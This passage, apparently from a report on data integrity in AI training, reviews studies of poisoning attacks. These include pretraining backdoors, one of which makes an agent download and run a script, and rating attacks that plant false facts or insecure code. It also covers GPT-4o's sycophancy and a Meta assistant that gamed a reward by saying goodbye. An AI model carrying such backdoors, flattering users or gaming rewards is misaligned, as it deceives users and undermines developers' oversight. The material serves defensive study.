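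Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, did examine it. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document was a passage of real text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs for each combination and some extra dataset sizes for the two smaller models.

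They measured success by perplexity, which is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed about

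250 × 260 billion / 12 billion ≈ 5,400

documents, where 260 billion and 12 billion are the numbers of tokens in the two datasets.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Clean data can therefore help if enough of it comes after the poison, although the 5,000 samples in the τ-Bench experiment were too few.

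Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They pretrained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens of web text and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents in the pretraining text were written to look like manuals or forum answers, and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from a fixed address. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and for 10.5% when it was a row of rare symbols. The rates for a single attempt are lower.

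The attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion for the file path. It weakened quickly as the amount of poison fell. With 2,500 documents and the rare symbols, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold, because a number that is enough for one behaviour may be far too small for another.

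For a company that fine-tunes, the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are the most relevant part of their study. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied after a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran each combination of clean and planted data five times. The number of planted examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundred times as much clean data made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. These results apply to planted examples at random positions in the data.

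Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that few people have studied how feasible this is. If an attacker plants examples, buying more data from honest suppliers won't neutralise them and will make a random sample less likely to contain one.

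## Ratings from users

A user who rates a chatbot's answers can also influence what those answers say, because a carefully chosen prompt can get the model to write the answer that the user wants to reward. The user's influence on training still seems much smaller than that of someone who supplies finished examples, because the developer stores the chat logs, its own model wrote every answer in them, and the user rated those answers with only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

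### From a click to a training signal

Suppose the router company puts rating buttons under its support assistant's answers. When a customer clicks one, the software stores the prompt x, the answer y and the rating f, which is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. All three have level 0 by the minimum rule. This includes the answer, even though the company's model wrote it, because the model was responding to a stranger's prompt.

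Developers can train an assistant on these records in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also train the assistant directly on the ratings, without a reward model. Two common methods for this are Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single ratings, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers.

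KTO and DPO both compare the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

r(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)].

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to answer y after prompt x, and p_ref is the frozen copy's probability. The value r starts at zero and rises as training makes the answer more likely. For each rated answer, KTO minimises

1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the copy overall. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 20%, so that r is about 3. If the user gave a thumbs up, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.43. After a thumbs down, the same change would raise it to 0.57, so training pushes the other way.

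DPO needs a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, and minimises

−log σ(β [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]).

The loss falls as the preferred answer scores higher relative to the rejected one. Neither formula includes who gave the rating or why. A click from a customer whose router now works has the same effect as a click from a competitor who wants the assistant to give bad advice.

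### LLM Hypnosis

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) mentions three reasons developers have considered user ratings low-risk. They believed that many honest ratings would dilute a few bad ones, that preference training mostly changes tone, and that users can't dictate what the model writes. The last belief comes close to the ownership error, since developers who hold it treat the answers as safe because their own model wrote them.

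The researchers, from MIT and IBM, studied an attacker with an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false one, then approves the answer only when it is false. The randomness matters because a rating can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, and adds little to one it always gives. Models complied often enough for this to work. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

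For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO. They used a script to assemble records like those an attacker would leave, rather than collecting clicks from real users. They mixed these records with ordinary preference data from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The standard set-up had 2,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned.

One target was an invented animal called a wag. After training, the researchers dropped the request for a random choice and asked the model which of two statements about wags was correct. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also put the question "What is a wag?" in the rated prompts.

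The second target was false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index fell 9% in one day. The third was code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's security certificate, which would let someone on the network intercept the traffic.

| Planted content | Poisoned records | Type of question | Poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51% or 65% |
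| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 80.7% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

In the news results, the unpoisoned model already chose the false headline 34% of the time. The standard attack added about 47 percentage points to that rate, and 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones added 39. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean records helped little because they covered other subjects and so didn't push the model away from the false headlines. As in the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the data.

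Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed about the same after the attacks and so gave no warning.

### What the experiment leaves open

A multiple-choice question shows the model the false answer, whereas a real user would just ask what a wag is. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about invented animals and financial news, the model went back to what it had learned before, even with datasets of up to 5,000 records, 40% of them poisoned. It gave false answers 16% of the time once 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned.

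Having the model write the answers did provide some protection here. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues wrote training records directly, pairing the plain question with the false answer. When 200 of the 2,000 records were of this kind, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of its open-ended answers. An ordinary user has to use an odd prompt to make the model give the false answer, and what the model learns from that prompt doesn't carry over easily to normal questions.

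The insecure code carried over much better. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to change which way it tended to use. If so, such ratings may be a greater risk to coding assistants than to encyclopaedic answers.

DPO also gave much weaker results than KTO, although the researchers describe the effects as comparable. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the model before training, and 5% for open-ended ones.

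Both models in the training experiments had 7 billion parameters, and nobody tested the attack on a commercial pipeline. A large developer may filter ratings, combine them with other signals or use them only to decide which conversations to study. The experiments show that ratings from an ordinary account can change a small model's behaviour, but not that a few hundred clicks would change ChatGPT.

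### Earlier attacks on preference data

Earlier studies mostly gave the attacker more access than an ordinary user has. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) came closest to the ordinary user's position. Its attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and picks the better of two model answers. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and always picks the more harmful answer, hoping to train the model to obey any harmful request containing that word.

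The researchers simulated this by changing prompts and swapping labels in a public dataset from Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73% to 42.5% when the secret word was present. Without the word, accuracy remained at about 74%.

Getting the backdoor into the final assistant took about 5% of the data, ten times as much as poisoning the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer labels anything, and the poisoned reward model can reward only the harmful answers the assistant happens to write. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder, or when the developer ran reinforcement learning over the data twice. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both training stages used the same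 prompts. They thought 5% was probably impractical for an attacker, but warned that automatically adding feedback from millions of untrusted chat users could make preference data harder to check.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add complete records, including the answers, to public datasets that developers download. The planted answers mentioned a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer favourably or unfavourably. One of the two datasets took its preferences from Reddit votes, so strangers had in effect written its labels even before the attack.

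The researchers added poisoned examples equal to 1% of the Reddit dataset and 4.6% of an Anthropic dataset. On average, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answers higher than the original good ones about 90% of the time for the Reddit data and 88% for the Anthropic data, compared with 65% and 22% for clean reward models.

The assistant then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the developer's software trained it on the answer with the highest reward. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted the attack as successful if at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and the share was rising. Favourable mentions spread most easily, reaching 95% or more in 10 of 12 cases.

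In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models trained with DPO under similar attacks. In one test, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the records to mention a brand or a political subject. When a trigger phrase was present, this raised the frequency of such mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the increase was 31 points with 7 billion parameters, 78 with 14 billion and 54 with 32 billion.

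| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share that affected the reward model | Poisoned share that affected the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | About 5%, or 3% in easier cases |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole records, including answers | 1% to 4.6% | 1% to 4.6%, with planted answers in the fine-tuning data too |
| Fu and colleagues | Whole records, including answers | No reward model | 3% to 5%, with large differences between models |
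| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | No reward model | 10% in most tests, about 1% for false news |

The 1% in the last row comes from an easier attack, so it doesn't show that attacks have become five times as efficient since 2023. Rando and Tramèr wanted a model to obey every kind of harmful request in its own words, while in the false-news test the model only had to pick a headline. KTO also trains the model directly on the answer the attacker approved, so the attack doesn't have to work through a separate reward model.

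### GPT-4o and ratings without an attacker

Ratings can mislead a developer even when every user is sincere. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic in ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

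Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The user test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well on both.

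OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

The ratings were genuine records of what people liked. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can honestly report that they enjoyed an encouraging answer, but they can't yet know whether the advice was sound. OpenAI owned the ratings and had no reason to think anyone had faked them, but neither fact made the ratings good evidence of the answers' quality.

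OpenAI published no figures on how much the ratings contributed, and the same update included several other changes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolates the effect better. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They then trained three assistants that differed only in how much weight this prediction received alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

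| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The assistant with the highest weight learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in every turn. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

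The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the assistant for properly refusing a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the ratings that discouraged safe refusals but saw little improvement. In the end they did no major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. This shows that a large company has trained on user reactions without thoroughly removing hostile ones, but not that the LLM Hypnosis attack would work at Meta, whose reward model learned from a million examples.

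Some sincere ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer survey-style questions without having a real opinion. For 18.6% of prompts in two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority view on whether a response was harmful. The data came from annotators rather than chatbot users, who may put more or less thought into a quick rating.

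### Limiting the influence of ratings

A developer could cap the number of ratings it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 100 records used in the false-news test. The cap would stop a casual attacker, but how well it works against a determined one depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

Meta has used a related limit in its social chat products, where users create characters for other people to talk to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. The rule is meant to keep the conversations varied, but it also restricts the influence of any one character's creator. It doesn't limit how many characters a person creates or how many ratings one user gives.

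The same team also reduced the role of ratings by basing the main reward on judgements from trained annotators. It chose these because it could control their quality more closely and found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried several user signals, including hearts and written comments, but used only predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation of the chat to help select examples for fine-tuning. Users could still affect which answers the model learned from, but less directly than under KTO.

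Developers can also change how they combine conflicting judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats users and annotators as voters who may misreport their preferences to steer a model. Ordinary preference training resembles a Borda count, in which an option gets a point for every option ranked below it on each voter's list. A voter can help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last. The paper suggests asking people for more detailed feedback and using rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote.

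Rules for aggregating ratings need several people to judge the same or similar answers, but a chat log usually contains one person's rating of one answer. In the LLM Hypnosis experiment, the ordinary records weren't about wags, so a voting rule would have found no honest majority on the question. Aggregation is more promising for common subjects, if honest users prefer the better answer. It wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy if most users liked being flattered.

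Researchers are also trying to make training methods more robust. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences. According to the paper, earlier research dealt mostly with random errors and left a gap in defences against deliberate attacks on stored preference data. Protection against random errors may not be enough, because attackers choose errors that point in the same direction. In tests by Fu and colleagues, rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, reduced the average effect of their attack only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7.

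Defences against reversed labels may also miss attacks through prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that someone who can only flip labels is limited to a fixed set of comparisons. A chatbot user can create new ones. If the user asks the model to pick at random between a true sentence and a false one, neither choice is wrong, so a thumbs up for the false sentence may not look like a labelling error.

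To catch the simplest version of the LLM Hypnosis attack, a developer could compare each approved answer with the prompt and hold back records in which the user had supplied most of the answer's wording. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a filter. It would also catch people who ask the model to correct their own text, and an attacker could evade it by describing the desired answer instead of quoting it. The paper's insecure-code prompts would be harder to catch because they named only the setting that turned off the security check and left the model to write the rest of the program.

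## Labels bought from annotators

Meta's chatbot team relied more on trained annotators than on user ratings. Annotators are paid to write, grade or compare text that developers use to train or test models, and each judgement is called a label. A developer that buys labels can specify the task and the annotators' qualifications, and under the contract it normally owns the labels. But it often buys them from a vendor instead of hiring annotators itself. The vendor may find workers through a recruiter, and a worker may pass the job to someone the vendor doesn't know about.

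### From the developer to the person at the keyboard

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, describes the chain as one worker saw it. Katya, a pseudonym, was looking for work after AI had taken over much of her field, content marketing. A company called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting on LinkedIn at $45 an hour or more, and the link led to Mercor, which sells training data. Katya suspected a scam and closed the page, but a few weeks later she was invited to apply to Mercor. After an interview with an AI, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Workers at a later stage reviewed the results. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the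 client".

The project ended within days. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing. The job was to grade conversations between a chatbot and its users. Katya was afraid of losing this work too, so she kept going until she had to sleep. Mercor's records could show that an approved person was at an approved computer for all those hours, but not how carefully she was reading by the end.

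| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Payment, confidentiality, ownership of the labels, rules for the work | Whether the worker follows the rules |
| Identity check | Somebody presented a real person's documents | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Login and network address | Which account submitted a label, and through which connection | Who that person is and where they are |
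| Monitoring software | Activity on one computer | Use of a second device, and how much attention the worker paid |
| Degree certificate | Training in a subject, if somebody verifies it | Care taken over a particular label |

Under the minimum rule, a label can be trusted no more than the person who chose it or any program that person consulted. The vendor's records may be wrong about the person and may omit the program.

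### Rented accounts and false experts

Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, sets pay according to the worker's country, so work done through a Canadian account pays much more than work done through a Kenyan one. To open an account, a person submits a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in verified accounts. Some people sell their accounts, while others keep them, let somebody abroad do the work, and split the pay. The worker connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the account's country.

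Using a false name, the reporters offered workers 40% of an account's earnings and spoke to six people in Kenya. One said that the Canadian owner of another account paid him half. A second said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and received nothing, so some sellers are swindlers. The reporters relied heavily on what buyers and sellers said, and didn't estimate how many accounts are rented. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work.

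Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The work called for subject experts, but internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text generated with GPT. A former manager who reviewed submissions said nobody verified the degrees clients required. Some people Scale caught reportedly returned by using a VPN to hide their location. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents describe what workers submitted, so they don't establish how much of it Google received.

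Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) cites former employees who said that a manager on Mercor's Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, an anonymous former employee adds that the project required PhD-level computer science and that the father did most of the work. Even if he did it well, a buyer who expects a pool of experts gets less independent judgement when one person does most of the work. Forbes also reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks.

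Someone who fraudulently works on a rented account has no authority to supply labels, so those labels lack integrity even when they are correct. Carelessness does not affect integrity, but a bored worker on their own account can still supply useless labels.

Most of the people in these reports seem to have wanted money rather than influence over a model. But *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor for several AI companies who said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too. One person among hundreds would normally supply far less than the 5% of the data that Rando and Tramèr needed to get a backdoor into a finished assistant.

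### Annotators who consult a language model

A worker paid by the task can earn more per hour by letting a chatbot do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how often this happened on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In June 2023, 44 workers wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts for $1 each. The researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on summaries by ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate on test examples and flagged 46% of the new summaries as machine-written, or 33% at a stricter threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together range from 20% to 61%.

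A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies. They estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about a third of the summaries came from language models. They then randomly divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task. The estimate was 27.6% when they did nothing to discourage model use, and 15.9% when they directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Workers' own admissions were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people identified by strong signs, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT website, admitted using a model.

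Later studies of online surveys and research tasks also find model use, but they don't agree on how to measure it:

- *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports that detectors flagged an average of 30.55% of responses in studies conducted after 2022. They also flagged some from before 2022, which the researchers treated as false alarms because few people had access to such models then.
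- According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), classifiers, signs in people's behaviour and self-reports give different estimates.
- In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen model-written responses. This counts researchers, not responses.
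- *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined copying and pasting by 250 survey participants. At least one such action occurred in 30.7% of responses, too many for a single one to prove anything. Stricter rules can miss people who use a browser extension to write the answer.

These rates may not apply to preference labels. Choosing the better of two answers takes one click, so a hurried worker may find guessing easier than asking a chatbot. Commercial vendors may also forbid model use, whereas workers in the first Prolific study received no instructions about it.

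Bans don't stop everyone. Cox found that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using AI, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. An internal document tells reviewers on the OpenAI projects not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. In the Mechanical Turk study, the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

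A model's help can improve the work. On Prolific, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model retained 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. That might satisfy a buyer who just wants good summaries, but one who wants to know how people judge a chatbot's answers could end up paying for judgments made by another chatbot.

### Test questions and duplicate labels

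One common control is to mix in test questions whose answers the buyer or vendor already knows. Suppose the router company asks annotators to mark its support assistant's answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and includes ten that its engineers have already judged. The chance that someone who guesses will get at least eight right is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055,

or about 5%. Requiring eight correct answers would therefore catch most people who guess, and anyone who always gives the wrong answer. It wouldn't catch a saboteur who recognised the test questions, or a worker whose chatbot knew the answers. Test questions need clear answers, and a chatbot is more likely to get those right. They also don't suit every task. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to choose answers according to their own opinions.

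Another control is to have two or more people label the same items separately. Agreement suggests that they were paying attention, but two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. The chance level p_e is the share on which they would agree if each approved and rejected items at the same rates but ignored their content. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

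Suppose annotators A and B judge the same 100 answers. Both approve 60 and both reject 20. They disagree on the other 20, with each approving ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. Each approves 70 and rejects 30, which gives

p_e = 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

For graded scores, researchers often use weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated answers from Nvidia, reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 in its initial labels and 0.706 in its final labels. To raise agreement, the researchers and their vendor, Scale AI, removed annotators they didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. They also collected up to five labels per item and kept the three that agreed most. They left about half of all the labels out of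 the dataset.

Some of that increase probably reflects better work, but the selection would raise kappa anyway. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three will give the same answer. Keeping the three that agree most would produce a kappa of 1 from random answers. Graded scores allow more disagreement, so the effect on HelpSteer2 is smaller.

### When copying looks like agreement

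Suppose the engineers later check all 100 answers and find that 70 are good and 30 are bad. Annotators C and D both pasted every answer into the same chatbot and copied its verdicts. The chatbot approved all 70 good answers and 15 bad ones that sounded convincing. D misclicked twice, rejecting one good answer and approving one bad one.

C and D agree on 98 answers. Each approves 85, so p_e is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.92. For comparison, suppose A and B worked separately and made the same mistake on only two answers. If an engineer reviews every disagreement and settles it correctly, the results are:

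| | A and B, working separately | C and D, copying from one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which they agree | 80 | 98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Disagreements for the engineer to settle | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 2 | 15 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if the annotators chose independently of each other and of the item. It doesn't distinguish whether the remaining agreement comes from the answers they both read or from a chatbot they both consulted. C and D's shared mistakes count as agreement, and the engineer never sees them.

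Collecting five labels and keeping the three that agree most could make this worse. If each annotator has a 30% chance of copying from the same chatbot, about 16% of five-person groups will contain at least three who copy. Their identical labels would pass the filter, which could discard the labels from the two people who had read the answer.

There is some evidence that using models makes workers' responses more alike. In the Prolific study, summaries attributed to a model scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written responses, 31.8% reported high similarity between workers' responses.

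Annotators who use a model openly can still move towards its answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected over 7,000 labels from 410 annotators on subjective tasks, and showed some of them a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. Language models appeared to perform better when scored against these labels.

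The router company could include test questions that popular chatbots get wrong. An annotator who repeatedly made the same mistakes as one chatbot would be worth investigating. The company would have to replace the questions as chatbots improved.

### What a good vendor can add

Vendors can recruit people whom a rating button would rarely reach. Fortune (2025) reports that Scale AI began with large numbers of contractors labelling text and images, then gradually added better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. An expert may notice a mistake in a fluent answer that other annotators would approve.

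Vendors can also test people before giving them paid work. Candidates for *HelpSteer* (2023), HelpSteer2's predecessor, had to complete preliminary assignments, including an English test. Unlike a certificate, such a test measures what the person taking it can do, but anyone who later rents the account also benefits from the pass. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every part of the dataset and attributes this to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of samples with high disagreement.

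A record of which worker produced each label may be the most useful thing a vendor can supply. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used 3,603 annotators in five countries, hired through a labelling platform. Its researchers could count the conversations each person had completed, and although the median was 26, some people had done many more. With such a record, a buyer can see how heavily a dataset depends on a few people, and can remove all of an account's labels before training if the account proves fraudulent.

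The vendor's name is also worth keeping with each label. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators gave strong preferences more often, while those at Translated, a second vendor, more often called one answer only slightly better. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to be more decisive. But the vendors worked on different material, with Translated handling the multilingual part, so the cause is uncertain. A buyer who merged the files without the vendors' names couldn't investigate the difference.

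A worker history still tracks an account rather than a person. If three people have shared an account, the buyer can delete all its labels but can't tell which came from the person who did the work properly.

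## Evaluation sets and leaderboards

Outsiders also write much of the material developers use to test models. A wrong reference answer in a popular test affects the score of every model tested on it, whereas a wrong label in a training set affects the models trained on that set. Developers use test scores to decide which models to release, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

### Who writes the parts of a test

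Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, which a model has to fix by changing the code. Chatbot Arena lets visitors type their own prompts instead of using fixed questions. A visitor reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

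| | HLE | SWE-bench Verified | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nearly 1,000 outside specialists | People who reported problems in 12 Python projects | Visitors |
| Reference answers | The same specialists | The programmers who fixed the problems | None |
| Scoring | An OpenAI model compares each answer with the reference | Tests written by the projects' programmers | Visitors' votes, which software turns into ratings |
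| Test environment | A standard prompt | A copy of the project's code, set up by whoever runs the test | The Arena website |
| Who controls the test | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | SWE-bench's developers, and OpenAI, which chose the 500 tasks | The website's operator, LMArena |

The organisations in the bottom row wrote very few of the items. Anyone who trusts an HLE answer because the Center for AI Safety published it mistakes ownership for trustworthiness, unless the Center also checked that answer.

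The environment can affect a score even if the questions are sound. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group, which runs the benchmark independently, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Epoch expects this to make a negligible difference. It also deletes each project's later history, because a model could find the human programmer's solution there.

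Scoring code can be wrong too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-Bench counted some empty responses as successes. Even correct scoring code measures only performance on the task, so an agent can keep its score after being backdoored.

### Label errors in older test sets

Researchers long paid more attention to wrong labels in training data than in test data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their software flagged items whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where workers judged only a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with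 it.

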